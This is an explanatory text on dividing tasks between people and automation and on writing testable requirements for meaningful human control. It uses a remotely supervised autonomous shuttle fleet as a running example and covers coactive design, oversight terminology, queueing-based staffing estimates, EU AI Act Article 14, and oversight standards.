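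This reply is convincing for events that nobody can count, but the shuttle company still has to decide whether to pay for a third operator or a better radio link. Engineers in the nuclear industry have combined STPA with fault trees, using STPA to find the scenarios and fault trees to help assess them. The company could similarly measure how often the picture arrives late and how long requests wait, and use those figures to rank the scenarios that depend on them. It has no comparable figure for an operator's false belief about the "proceed" button, but it should not rank that scenario last merely because its probability is unknown.

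## Dividing tasks between people and machines

In the accident with the crouching delivery driver, nobody had the task of checking the last half metre in front of the shuttle. The operator thought the shuttle was doing it, while the engineers who suspended braking at close range had relied on the operator. Function allocation means deciding which tasks people do, which the machine does and which they share. For each task, designers have to settle who senses, who decides, who acts and who checks the result. They must also settle whose command prevails when the operator and the software disagree.

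### Lists of strengths and levels of automation

The oldest approach is to give each task to either the person or the machine, whichever does it better. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published a list of what each does better in a report on air traffic control. They listed people as better at recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines as better at reacting quickly, repeating a task exactly and applying force smoothly. The shuttle designers can still use a Fitts list to make a sensible first draft of the division of tasks, in which the software holds the lane and the operator works out what a police officer's wave means.

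Such a list treats tasks as separate items to hand out. In practice, problems of coordination remain, although an old remark from organisation theory, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) recall in *Coactive Design*, holds that they disappear if one takes the assignment of tasks literally. If the operator recognises the crouching driver and the software steers, the software must still receive her observation in time to act on it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, points out that the list also gives no guidance on maintaining the operator's skills and motivation.

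Fitts lists can also suggest the wrong goal for the machine. They credit people with "graceful degradation", meaning that their performance declines gradually instead of collapsing. Bainbridge advises engineers not to copy this in machines, because a control system that compensates for a growing fault also hides the fault until it can no longer compensate. A shuttle whose steering pulls to the left should report the fault, even if the software can still correct for it.

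A later approach is to decide separately how far to automate each part of a task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The best-known scale of automation has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts without regard to the person. At level 5 the computer carries out its proposal if the person approves, whereas at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. Designers then compare the options mainly by their effects on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill.

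The scale makes some important choices easy to state, such as whether a shuttle moves when the operator doesn't answer, which is the difference between levels 5 and 6. However, Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex plants, agree with another researcher that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from artificial tasks towards the problems of real operating environments.

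Some designers let the allocation change while the system runs. In one experiment that Bainbridge describes, the computer took over decisions when tasks piled up. The operator has to know which tasks the computer has taken, or the two will behave like a team without clear responsibilities. Operators may also resist the computer's allocation. Bainbridge quotes an observation that people let a computer assign most tasks when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. If a shuttle company counts on software to relieve its operators during a cloudburst, the operators could take work back at that moment.

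### An interdependence table for the parked lorry

Coactive design starts from how people and machines depend on one another. Johnson and colleagues call a dependency "hard" if the task cannot succeed without help and "soft" if help only improves the result, as when one colleague tells another that it has started to rain. They set three requirements for supporting either kind. Observability means each party, human or machine, can perceive what it needs to know about the other's state, the task and the surroundings. Predictability means each can rely on the other's actions when choosing its own. Directability means each can influence what the other does.

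One of their examples closely resembles the parked lorry. In Terrence Fong's work on remotely operated vehicles, a robot could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether one was passable. When it could not, it sent a picture to a person's handheld computer with a yes-or-no question, such as whether it could drive through. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided by itself. For a shuttle about to enter the oncoming lane, the designers would probably make it wait for an answer.

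The designers find the dependencies by dividing the task into subtasks and rating each party twice, once as the performer and once as a supporter. Johnson and colleagues record the ratings as colours, but the table below uses words instead.

| Subtask | Shuttle performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Shuttle supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a parked lorry from one in a queue | Unreliable | Improves reliability by noticing that the driver is unloading | Reliable | Saves time by showing how long the lorry has stood still |
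| Measure the gap | Reliable | Cannot help | Unreliable from video | Improves reliability by marking the width on the picture |
| Check for people close to the lorry | Unreliable within half a metre | Improves reliability if the console shows the front corners | Unreliable because of blind spots | Improves reliability by highlighting movement |
| Decide to enter the oncoming lane | Not permitted alone | Essential, by giving permission | Reliable if the view is clear | Improves reliability by reporting oncoming traffic |
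| Steer past the lorry | Reliable | Cannot help, because the picture arrives late | Unable | Cannot make this option workable |
| Recognise that the manoeuvre is over | Reliable | Improves reliability by noticing a shuttle that is stuck | Unreliable when other shuttles need attention | Improves reliability by reporting that it is back in its lane |

Only the shuttle can steer, so the engineers must make its steering reliable. Johnson and colleagues faced the same situation with a walking robot. With half a second of network delay, the operator could do little to help the robot balance, so the team put much of its effort into the walking software.

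The check for people is more troubling because neither the human nor the machine can do it reliably, and both would miss a driver crouching at the front corner. The engineers therefore have to improve at least one of the checks before dividing the subtask between human and machine.

The console therefore has to show the width of the gap, in addition to the front corners and the age of the picture, which the analysts had already required. The shuttle has to display its intended path before it moves, so that the operator approves a particular manoeuvre rather than a general request to continue. Observability applies in both directions, so the console also has to signal to the shuttle whether the operator still has its picture open. The shuttle waits if she turns to another vehicle before it has left its lane.

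The table also leads to two rules about authority:

- Only the operator may permit a shuttle to enter the oncoming lane, and if she does not answer, it stays where it is.
- Her permission covers one obstacle and lapses once the shuttle has passed it.

They add to the earlier rules that "stop" overrides "proceed" and that a shuttle still brakes for people while it passes an obstacle. Under the braking rule, if the software misclassifies a windblown bag as a child, the shuttle stops in the oncoming lane and the operator cannot order it forward. She therefore needs a command that the present console lacks, to back the shuttle into its own lane, and a rear view to reverse safely. Johnson and colleagues expect the remedy for one dependency to create another in this way. For example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to find the way then needs some means of telling the dog where to go.

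A levels scale would not have shown most of this. The console in the accident and the redesigned one are both at level 5, because with both the shuttle proposes to pass and the operator approves. Rating the four parts of the task separately would show that her decision depends on information the machine gathers, but not that the front corner is missing from the picture, that her permission has to lapse, or that she needs a reverse command.

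Johnson and colleagues used their method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition held by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each of the 26 teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, drive a vehicle and connect a hose. Their team came first with 52 out of 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39.

At first the team recorded a successful grasp of the hose and had the robot replay it. This kept failing because the robot could not verify its own grip and the automation no longer let the operator check it. The team then showed the operator each step in advance, but a failed step still meant starting again. The approach worked well only when the operator could also change, repeat or skip steps. In five competition runs with this version, the team used 50 recorded sequences, and half needed no intervention. Eight of the 50 failed, and the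 operator recovered from all eight failures.

A win in one competition does not isolate the effect of a design method, because the teams also differed in their software and operators. The winning operator also had only one robot to look after, whereas a shuttle operator has six. The more soft dependencies the company supports, the more that operator's attention will be divided. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide only as much observability, predictability and directability as their chosen relationships need.

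### Team design patterns and repeated redesign

Designers can compare whole arrangements early in a project by using team design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems of collaboration. An interdependence table is too detailed for this. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) presents ten patterns, most of which are meant to keep moral decisions with people. The paper defines a moral decision as any decision that affects human values such as safety or privacy.

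A surveillance drone could invade civilians' privacy by flying low over them. In one pattern for preventing this, an operator watches the drone and takes over when civilians appear. In another, people decide before the flight that the drone must stay high above civilians, and the drone carries out that decision. Designers can also combine the two, or have software recognise morally sensitive situations and refer them to a person.

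The definition of a moral decision covers almost everything a shuttle does near a pedestrian, so the approach depends on separating machines that make moral decisions from machines that carry out decisions people have already made. A guided torpedo carries out a human decision, but a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship is harder to classify, and van Diggelen and colleagues concede that there is no clear boundary. The shuttle company could use the patterns to compare arrangements, but it would need other grounds for deciding what to automate.

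van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, classify control by what it demands of people.

| Pattern | What people need | In the shuttle fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One person controls the machine in real time | An accurate picture of the present situation | An operator helps a shuttle past a lorry |
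| Several people control it in real time | Enough knowledge between them, and a way to share it | One operator halts a shuttle while a colleague talks to the fire crew |
| People give exact instructions in advance | The ability to foresee the situations that matter | A manager closes a street for the market |
| People set a goal in advance | Foresight, and an understanding of how the machine turns goals into actions | A manager orders extra capacity after a football match, and software chooses the routes |
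| People and machine work as a team | Trust that experience has justified | An operator and the software work out a diversion together |

Designers should choose a pattern whose demands they can meet. Patterns further down the table need more complex technology and make it harder to say who is responsible, so there should be a compelling reason to use them, such as poor communications or too many machines to supervise. The 2025 paper describes control through full human–machine teaming as "not yet feasible". Even exact instructions can fail, for instance if a planner routes a drone around a village's sacred buildings but does not foresee a funeral procession along the route.

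No pattern guarantees control, so the 2023 chapter places the patterns in a repeated cycle of analysis, design and evaluation. Analysts study the technology, the setting and where human values conflict. Designers then propose an arrangement, and evaluators ask whether people feel in control, have enough time, expertise and information to decide, and afterwards consider the team's behaviour acceptable. The answers become requirements for the next cycle.

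The researchers began such a cycle for the Dutch Ministry of Defence with an unarmed robot dog that searches for victims after an explosion. Eight soldiers tried the idea in virtual reality and attended a workshop a week later. Some wanted control, but not if it meant approving many of the robot's actions, so the researchers added a requirement to limit communication. Others felt less in control when they didn't know what the robot was doing out of sight, so the researchers added a requirement to show its location and activity. The soldiers also pointed out that a camera 70 centimetres above the ground may miss victims whom a standing person would see.

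Eight people gave these opinions about a robot that did not yet exist, so the opinions do not show that the next design would work. But they exposed a conflict between two reasonable aims while the design was still easy to change. The shuttle company could learn as much by showing its operators a mock-up of the lorry display before the engineers write its software.

### The ironies of automation

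When designers automate every task they can, people are left with the rest. Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process plants, observed that the remaining tasks may be an arbitrary collection, with little support for the people who do them. Some designers consider operators unreliable and try to remove them, but still rely on them for the problems the designers could not solve.

Handling easy cases helps prepare people for hard ones. A shuttle operator now resolves about 80 requests in an eight-hour shift. If an update lets the shuttles handle nine out of ten themselves, about eight will remain, all of them difficult. An operator who no longer guides shuttles around ordinary lorries gradually loses a feel for how the shuttles move, but must still guide one around a lorry that has shed its load.

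Bainbridge shows that both manual and mental skills fade when they are not used. An expert brings a process smoothly to a new state with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of monitoring, a former expert may perform like a novice. Yet people usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Early operators of automated plants could draw on years of manual work, but their successors don't have that experience.

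Operators also lack recent knowledge of the situation. In manual plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A shuttle operator who opens the picture from a stranded vehicle has had no such preparation. Constant watching doesn't solve this, because even highly motivated people can only concentrate for about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The company can install an alarm instead, but somebody still has to notice when it fails.

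Bainbridge suggests several design choices that reduce the problem. Where stopping is simple and has only minor consequences, the machine should stop automatically, as a shuttle can on most streets. Where a failure leaves only seconds to react, the automatic response must be reliable. If engineers cannot make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. For slower failures, operators can work by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. The shuttle company could have operators guide some vehicles past lorries, with automatic braking active, even after the software can do so without help. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies as well as responses to known faults.

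The console could also replay the previous 20 seconds when a shuttle requests help, giving the operator some of the context that a continuous observer would have. If operators are to check the software's decisions, the software may have to decide more slowly, or by simpler rules, than it otherwise could. Bainbridge accepts that loss of efficiency because people cannot check reasoning they cannot follow.

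The Dutch soldiers' comments favour displays that show what a machine is doing out of sight. Results from the older robotics competition suggest that operators recover better if they can inspect and change automated steps. Neither study lasted long enough to measure whether skills fade over months. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea to the usual remedies of training, procedures, design and further automation, any of which may worsen the problem it is meant to solve. An extra alarm, for example, gives a busy operator one more thing to check. The company should therefore treat each remedy as a change to the operator's job and look for new dependencies before adopting it.

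Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training, because people seldom need to intervene in them. A manager who sees operators with little to do is more likely to cut the training budget, or to give each operator more shuttles.

### Why "human in the loop" cannot serve as a specification

Many organisations try to settle how to divide tasks by requiring a "human in the loop". Suppose the town's permit requires a human to be "in the loop" whenever a shuttle passes an obstacle. The company could install a console on which each shuttle waits for an operator's approval, or one on which it proceeds after ten seconds unless the operator objects. It could also employ staff to label the previous day's recordings so that engineers can train the next version of the software. People already use the phrase for all three arrangements,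 but only the first would make a shuttle wait for somebody's judgement.

The phrase "human in the loop" has several origins, and its meaning varies among them. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), in aviation it refers to a user who prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to a person who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning to a person whose interactions provide data for further training. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of manufacturing research, describes another arrangement, in which the system recommends an action and the operator evaluates it and carries it out.

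Singh and Szajnfarber (2023) reviewed systems ranging from missile defence to email and found the same label applied to very different architectures. Two modes of the US Army's Patriot air defence system illustrate the difference. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator intervenes, so it can attack even if the operator is incapacitated. Singh and Szajnfarber describe the operator as "in the loop" in the first mode and "on the loop" in the second.

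Baum and Laux, in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), treat the difference between a person in the loop and a person on the loop as one of kind rather than degree. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises their account. A person in the loop is constitutive, because the process produces no output without that person's contribution. A person on the loop is corrective, because they are outside the normal chain of causes but can change or stop what it produces. Baum and Laux regard human oversight as corrective. Oversight can also take the form of periodic review, but a later review would not help a driver whom a shuttle had already hit.

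The shuttle operator has a constitutive role when she permits a shuttle to pass the lorry, and at the same time a corrective role towards the five others, which drive on unless she stops them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates a task layer, where people and AI do the work, from an oversight layer that monitors it and may intervene. When the operator decides whether a shuttle may pass the lorry, she belongs to the task layer, and the only immediate check on her decision is the automatic braking. Singh and Szajnfarber include such reversed arrangements in their framework, with AI in the oversight role that people usually have.

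Even a precise label would not show that the arrangement works. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people who must approve every decision start rubber-stamping when there are too many, and that people who monitor a system become less vigilant over time. People who only set objectives and review overall performance can cover more systems, but they notice harm to individuals late. The book therefore recommends combining these forms of oversight according to what is at stake.

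A system may also keep the label "human in the loop" while the human's role changes. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all practitioners described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected a move to supervision on the loop. One practitioner, speaking about the energy industry, hoped to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. If the shuttle company did this by shortening the time an operator has to object, it could claim at every step that a human was still in the loop.

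A usable permit would specify the task and what happens if nobody answers. For example, it could require a shuttle to stay in its lane until an operator who can see its front corners approves the path on the screen, and to brake for people even after that approval. Hiring staff to label recordings would not satisfy this requirement.

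## Writing requirements that can be measured

Suppose the town's lawyers add one more clause to the permit: "The operator shall remain in control of the shuttle." Two inspectors could watch the same shift and disagree about whether the company complied. For example, they might disagree about whether an operator who stopped a shuttle four seconds after a child appeared was in control or just lucky.

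Engineers make such a clause testable by specifying four things it leaves open: how quickly the operator must act, what she needs to know, which commands she may give, and how much other work she may have at the time. These roughly cover the six dimensions of human control that the NATO group identified. For each one, the engineers set a threshold, describe a test that the company could fail, and state the conditions under which the threshold applies.

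### The time budget

A time requirement has to start from the available distance. On one street, parked vans hide the pavement, so an obstacle comes into view 40 metres ahead of a shuttle travelling at 8 metres per second. The table shows a favourable case, in which the operator is already watching this shuttle and decides in 2.5 seconds, half the time assumed in the earlier examples.

| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
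|---|---|---|
| The video reaches the console | 0.3 s | 2.4 m |
| The operator decides and presses "stop" | 2.5 s | 20.0 m |
| The command reaches the shuttle | 0.2 s | 1.6 m |
| The shuttle brakes at 3 m/s² | 2.7 s | 10.7 m |
| Total | 5.7 s | 34.7 m |

The braking distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration, so here it is 64/6 = 10.7 metres. The shuttle stops 5.3 metres short of the obstacle. At full speed it covers that distance in about 0.7 seconds, which is the most extra delay the company can allow.

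If the operator first spends two seconds on another shuttle, the stopping distance grows by 16 metres to 50.7 metres. The shuttle has travelled the whole 40 metres by the time the command arrives, so it hits the obstacle at full speed. With a delay of one second, the brakes start to act 8 metres before the obstacle, and the shuttle hits it at 4 m/s. If wet leaves reduce the deceleration to 2 m/s², braking takes 16 metres, and the shuttle needs the full 40 metres even with an attentive operator, which leaves no margin.

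Remote stopping therefore cannot be the main safeguard on this street. An operator takes three minutes to settle a request, so it is optimistic to assume a distraction of only two seconds. Lowering the speed compensates only for short delays. At 6.5 metres per second, the shuttle would stop within 40 metres even after a delay of five seconds. If the operator needed three minutes to finish another request, the shuttle would have to travel at about 0.2 metres per second to stop within the same distance.

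The company has to write the main requirement for the automatic brakes instead. It could read: "From 8 m/s, the shuttle shall stop within 20 metres of the point at which a person comes into view, without help from an operator." The stop button is still useful against dangers that develop slowly, such as water rising in an underpass.

A time budget also shows who has to keep each delay short. The network supplier is responsible for half a second in total, the console designers and trainers influence the 2.5 seconds, and the brake supplier determines the last 10.7 metres. An update that improves the video but delivers it half a second later would use up most of the margin, and nobody would notice unless the supplier had its own limit to meet.

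An average is a poor limit for any of these delays. Operators who take 2.5 seconds on average may still take more than about 3.2 seconds over some decisions, and each of those ends in a collision. The threshold should include how often operators must meet it, for instance in 95 per cent of staged emergencies, and the testers then have to work out how many emergencies to stage.

### Capacity and waiting time

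Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can serve "fan-out". A common formula takes the time a machine runs without help, divides it by the time a person needs to handle a request, and adds one. For the shuttles, this gives 30/3 + 1 = 11, because the operator can handle ten three-minute requests from the others while one shuttle runs for 30 minutes. A manager might conclude that one operator can supervise nearly the whole fleet.

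That conclusion holds only if the requests arrive neatly in turn, one every three minutes. Real requests overlap. Engineers can estimate the resulting delay with a finite-source queue, a model in which a fixed number of machines send requests, and a machine that is waiting cannot send another. The calculation here assumes that running and handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short times and a few long ones. With *N* shuttles, the share of time in which the operator has no request to handle is

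*P*₀ = 1 / Σ [*N*!/(*N* − *k*)!] × (3/30)^*k*, summed from *k* = 0 to *N*.

For six shuttles, *P*₀, the proportion of time the operator is idle, is 0.485. The operator is busy 51.5 per cent of the time and handles 0.515/3 = 0.172 requests a minute, so each shuttle sends a request every 6/0.172 = 34.9 minutes on average. Of those minutes, the shuttle runs for 30 and gets the operator's help for three, which leaves a mean wait of 1.9 minutes. The same calculation for 11 shuttles gives a mean wait of 6.4 minutes.

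| Arrangement | Time each operator is busy | Mean wait | Requests that wait over five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, 6 shuttles | 52% | 1.9 min | 14% |
| One operator, 11 shuttles | 84% | 6.4 min | 47% |
| Two operators sharing a queue of 12 | 53% | 0.8 min | 4% |

The last row shows that the company can cut the delay without hiring anyone. If either operator may take the next request from any of the twelve shuttles, a shuttle no longer waits for one operator while the other is free. A requirement that operators answer 95 per cent of requests within five minutes would rule out the present arrangement and permit the shared queue.

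With sharing, operators will more often take over a shuttle they have not been following, so they will need extra time to understand its situation. If this raises the average handling time from three minutes to four, 13 per cent of requests wait over five minutes, and the advantage of sharing almost disappears. The company should measure the extra time before it changes the rota.

The model also treats shuttle problems as independent, but a cloudburst would cause problems for several shuttles within minutes. The workload requirement therefore needs a second part for several requests at once.

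The shortest mean wait in the table is about 45 seconds, while the time budget has 0.7 seconds to spare. Fan-out gives an upper limit on how many requests an operator can handle in a shift, but it does not show whether she can act in time when a child runs into the road.

### Four requirements in place of one sentence

The company can now replace the lawyers' clause. The time requirement applies only on streets where it relies on remote stopping at all.

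| Subject | Requirement and threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Time | In 95 per cent of cases, the brakes begin to act on an operator's command within 3.6 seconds of an obstacle coming into view at 40 metres | Testers stage obstacles on a closed track, using the network delays of a busy hour |
| Information | Before "proceed" works, the console shows the front corners, the gap and a picture less than half a second old, and operators find 95 per cent of the people close to the shuttle | Operators view staged scenes, some with a person crouching beside a wheel |
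| Authority | Either operator can stop any shuttle without approval, and in every trial it stays still until she or a supervisor lifts the command | Testers send "stop" in each driving mode while the other console sends "proceed" |
| Workload | Operators answer 95 per cent of requests within five minutes, and the last of four simultaneous requests within six | The company checks its log and stages four requests in the same minute |

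Someone still has to justify these thresholds. If the operator's view were the only protection for a crouching driver, missing one person in 20 would be unacceptable. That miss rate may be tolerable if the shuttle also brakes for people and moves at walking pace. The engineers can calculate how the two safeguards combine, but the town should decide how much risk is acceptable.

Authority is the easiest of the four to test on paper, but in practice operators probably lose it more easily than the others. An operator may have all the commands she needs but hesitate to use them because her manager complains about late journeys. The company could add a requirement that managers never count a precautionary stop against an operator, and an auditor could check the appraisal records to see whether it is met.

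### The four properties

These requirements concern what an operator needs to intervene. Meaningful human control also depends on whose reasons the machine follows (tracking) and who understands their responsibility for it (tracing). In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) try to make those conditions usable for designers. The researchers, from engineering, design and philosophy, brainstormed what might bring the conditions about and grouped their ideas into four properties.

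One property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". An operational design domain is the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as types of road and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which it ought to work. For example, a shuttle may be able to push slowly through a crowd at a vigil, but the town may not want it to. Engineers can enforce some limits with geofencing, which keeps a vehicle out of mapped areas. Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and cannot always express them in numbers. People therefore have to decide when the system may leave the domain, and they may decide not to use the system at all.

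Another property is that people and machines have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities. A dangerous mismatch occurs when a driver believes the car is in control while the software treats the driver as in control. Designers also have to choose how much the machine should represent. To deal with a pedestrian, a vehicle may need only the person's position and path, or also their age and likely intentions.

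People must also have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Following Flemisch, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. A shuttle operator who is helping one vehicle still has the authority to stop another, but not the ability. A manager who approves an AI system's hiring recommendations without examining them is in a similar position, despite having the final say.

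The remaining property is an explicit link between the machine's actions and the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Anyone who makes a morally important decision should know at the time that they answer for its effects, and investigators should be able to easily find the decisions that led to an outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be stricter than the original tracing condition, which did not require the link to be so visible.

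They consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, even together. Each property is a matter of degree, and they leave each project to choose the metrics and decide how much is enough. Their examples, automated driving and AI-based hiring, illustrate the properties but do not test whether systems designed this way are easier to control.

Engineers can turn the backward link into a requirement: "For any shuttle movement in the past year, the company shall name, within one working day, the people who approved the software version, speed cap, route and staffing then in force. It shall also show that each of them had received the list of known limitations before deciding." An auditor from the town tests this by picking 20 movements at random, most of them uneventful. The company passes if it gives full answers for at least 19 within the time limit. An answer such as "the planning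 department" fails because it doesn't name a person, and responsibility is easily lost when many people contribute to one decision.

A signature shows only that a manager received the list, so the auditor could also ask her what a shuttle does when its video link drops. If she does not know, she could not have understood what she was approving.

### Calvert's principles

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), Calvert, a traffic researcher at Delft, reviews how people apply meaningful human control in defence, automated driving and healthcare, compares it with related concepts such as certification and contestable AI, and derives nine principles.

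Tracking and tracing are two of the nine. Calvert also separates "distal" from "proximal" control. The town and the vehicle's designers have distal control because they influence the shuttle from a distance and over a long time. The operator and the shuttle's software have proximal control. Engineers should look at the whole system, including how its subsystems interact, and use meaningful human control both to design new systems and to evaluate existing ones. What they learn should lead to updates. Some updates are deliberate, such as a new speed limit, and others come from experience, as when an operator learns how the shuttles behave on ice.

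The other three principles are to involve a broad range of stakeholders in design and evaluation, to define clear roles where people and machines share control, and to provide redundancy, meaning safeguards that remain when another part of the system fails. Calvert notes that the theory of meaningful human control did not include redundancy, although he found it in the related work.

In his general framework, a remote supervisor can provide that redundancy if control by the machine and its user weakens. This is reasonable for a shuttle that has stopped behind a lorry and can wait, but not for the child in the road. A requirement based on the principle should say which failure the backup covers and how fast it has to work. The company could add a clause to its braking requirement:

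"The shuttle shall meet the 20-metre limit even if any one sensor, computer, radio link or operator is unavailable."

Braking takes 10.7 of the 20 metres, which leaves the backup about 1.2 seconds to detect the person and react. Engineers can test this by disabling one item at a time on a closed track and placing a dummy in the shuttle's path. They should also try conditions that could disable two items together. Heavy rain may blind both cameras, in which case the second camera adds little redundancy.

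Calvert presents the framework as guidance that engineers must adapt to each field. He finds tracking especially hard to capture, because people have to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. He explains how a hospital might apply the framework but reports no trial, so the principles are better suited to finding missing requirements than to proving that a system is under control.

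### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that covers certain sensitive uses and safety functions in regulated products. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers, who develop these systems or put them on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use.

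The people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
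- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

For certain remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers allow exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

Most of the five abilities concern information and authority. Article 14 sets no time limit and no maximum number of machines per person, but "effectively" and "commensurate with the risks" are better read as requiring the company to justify its delays and staffing. A company and a regulator could still easily disagree about the limits, and a control room with six shuttles per operator and a working stop button might appear to comply. The reference to a safe state is more specific, so a button that halts a shuttle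 on a level crossing would not meet it.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reports that there are still no clear standards for judging when oversight is effective or when overseers are sufficiently aware of automation bias. Awareness is hard to observe, so the shuttle company might test behaviour instead, for example by requiring operators on a simulator to reject at least nine out of ten unsafe paths that testers slip in among ordinary requests.

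The EU has postponed these duties through an amending law, the AI Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The high-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I.

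The shuttle company would also have to check whether Article 14 binds it directly. A recital in the amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) links the Act's rules on high-risk AI in products to the product laws in Section A of Annex I. When lawmakers passed the Act in 2024, they put vehicle-approval law in Section B and left requirements such as human oversight to later vehicle rules. Software that helps manage road traffic may separately fall under Annex III. The town can avoid the uncertainty by writing its own oversight requirements into the permit.

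### Standards for oversight and controllability

EU lawmakers leave much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if a system meets the relevant standard, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard for human oversight, EN 18229-3.

As of 7 October 2026, the standard is still a draft. DIN, the German standards institute, published its version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August, with public comments due by 7 October. Complying with the draft does not yet give a provider the presumption of conformity.

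The draft's structure suggests that its drafters recognised some of the problems in the control room. DIN's contents list includes clauses on the reaction timeframe, on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, on overload and conflict, and on testing for automation bias. It also separates retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. According to the scope statement in BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the document is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and is not specific to any sector. A standard with that scope can require the shuttle company to determine a reaction time, but it can hardly specify the right number of seconds for a street with parked vans.

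EN 18229-3 may not have to wait for a final vote. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional procedure to speed up AI standards, under which they skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and deal with the comments in the next version. If they use this procedure here, providers will have the standard sooner, but weaknesses raised in the enquiry could remain in the first edition. The quality management standard, EN 18286, is further along. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date EN 18286 starts to apply as a harmonised standard.

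DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists ISO/IEC DIS 42105, a draft international guide to human oversight that was open for comment until 16 February 2026. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification available since 2024, covers controllability, the property that lets a person or another outside agent intervene in how an AI system works. It describes how a controller observes the system's state, how the system changes state, how control passes between machine and person, and how engineers can verify these functions. It provides a framework, so engineers still have to set the limits for their own system.

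Its discussion of how control is transferred suggests a requirement that is missing from the company's table. When a shuttle behind a lorry requests help, the operator has to open its picture, watch what happened before it stopped, and confirm that she has taken over. If this takes 25 seconds, then during that time the software is no longer looking for a way past the lorry and the operator is not yet ready to approve one. The company already has a rule that a shuttle stays where it is while its request is unanswered. It could extend that rule to apply until the operator confirms, and require the console to show that the transfer is incomplete. Testers can interrupt the transfer at each step, for instance by closing the picture after ten seconds, and check that the shuttle does not move.

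## Testing whether people can in fact control the system

Suppose the shuttle company passes every test in its requirements. Its operators stop the staged shuttles in time, answer requests within five minutes and find the people crouching beside the wheels. Engineers use the term verification for checking that a system meets its requirements. The company also needs validation, which means checking that meeting those requirements actually gives people control.

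The search for a crouching driver shows how a system can pass verification and fail validation. In the test, operators look at staged scenes and know that some contain a hidden person. On the road, an operator may have cleared 400 lorries in a row without finding anyone, and may only glance at the front corners before pressing "proceed". The company has verified that operators find the driver when they search, but it hasn't validated that they will search on the road.

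TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, distinguishes the behaviour that safety requires, the behaviour that designers specify and the behaviour of the machine they build. A specification gap arises when designers misunderstand what the situation requires, and only validation can reveal it. An implementation gap arises when the machine departs from the specification, and verification should reveal it. TNO adds a testing gap, because nobody can test a vehicle in every situation where it must behave well.

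Verification and validation both require tests with operators as well as the machine. The supplier can measure the network delay and the braking distance on the machine alone, and the company needs both figures. But the operator's decision takes up most of the time allowed for a remote stop, so nobody can verify that time limit without operators. Validation needs them even more, because it depends on how they behave when busy or bored.

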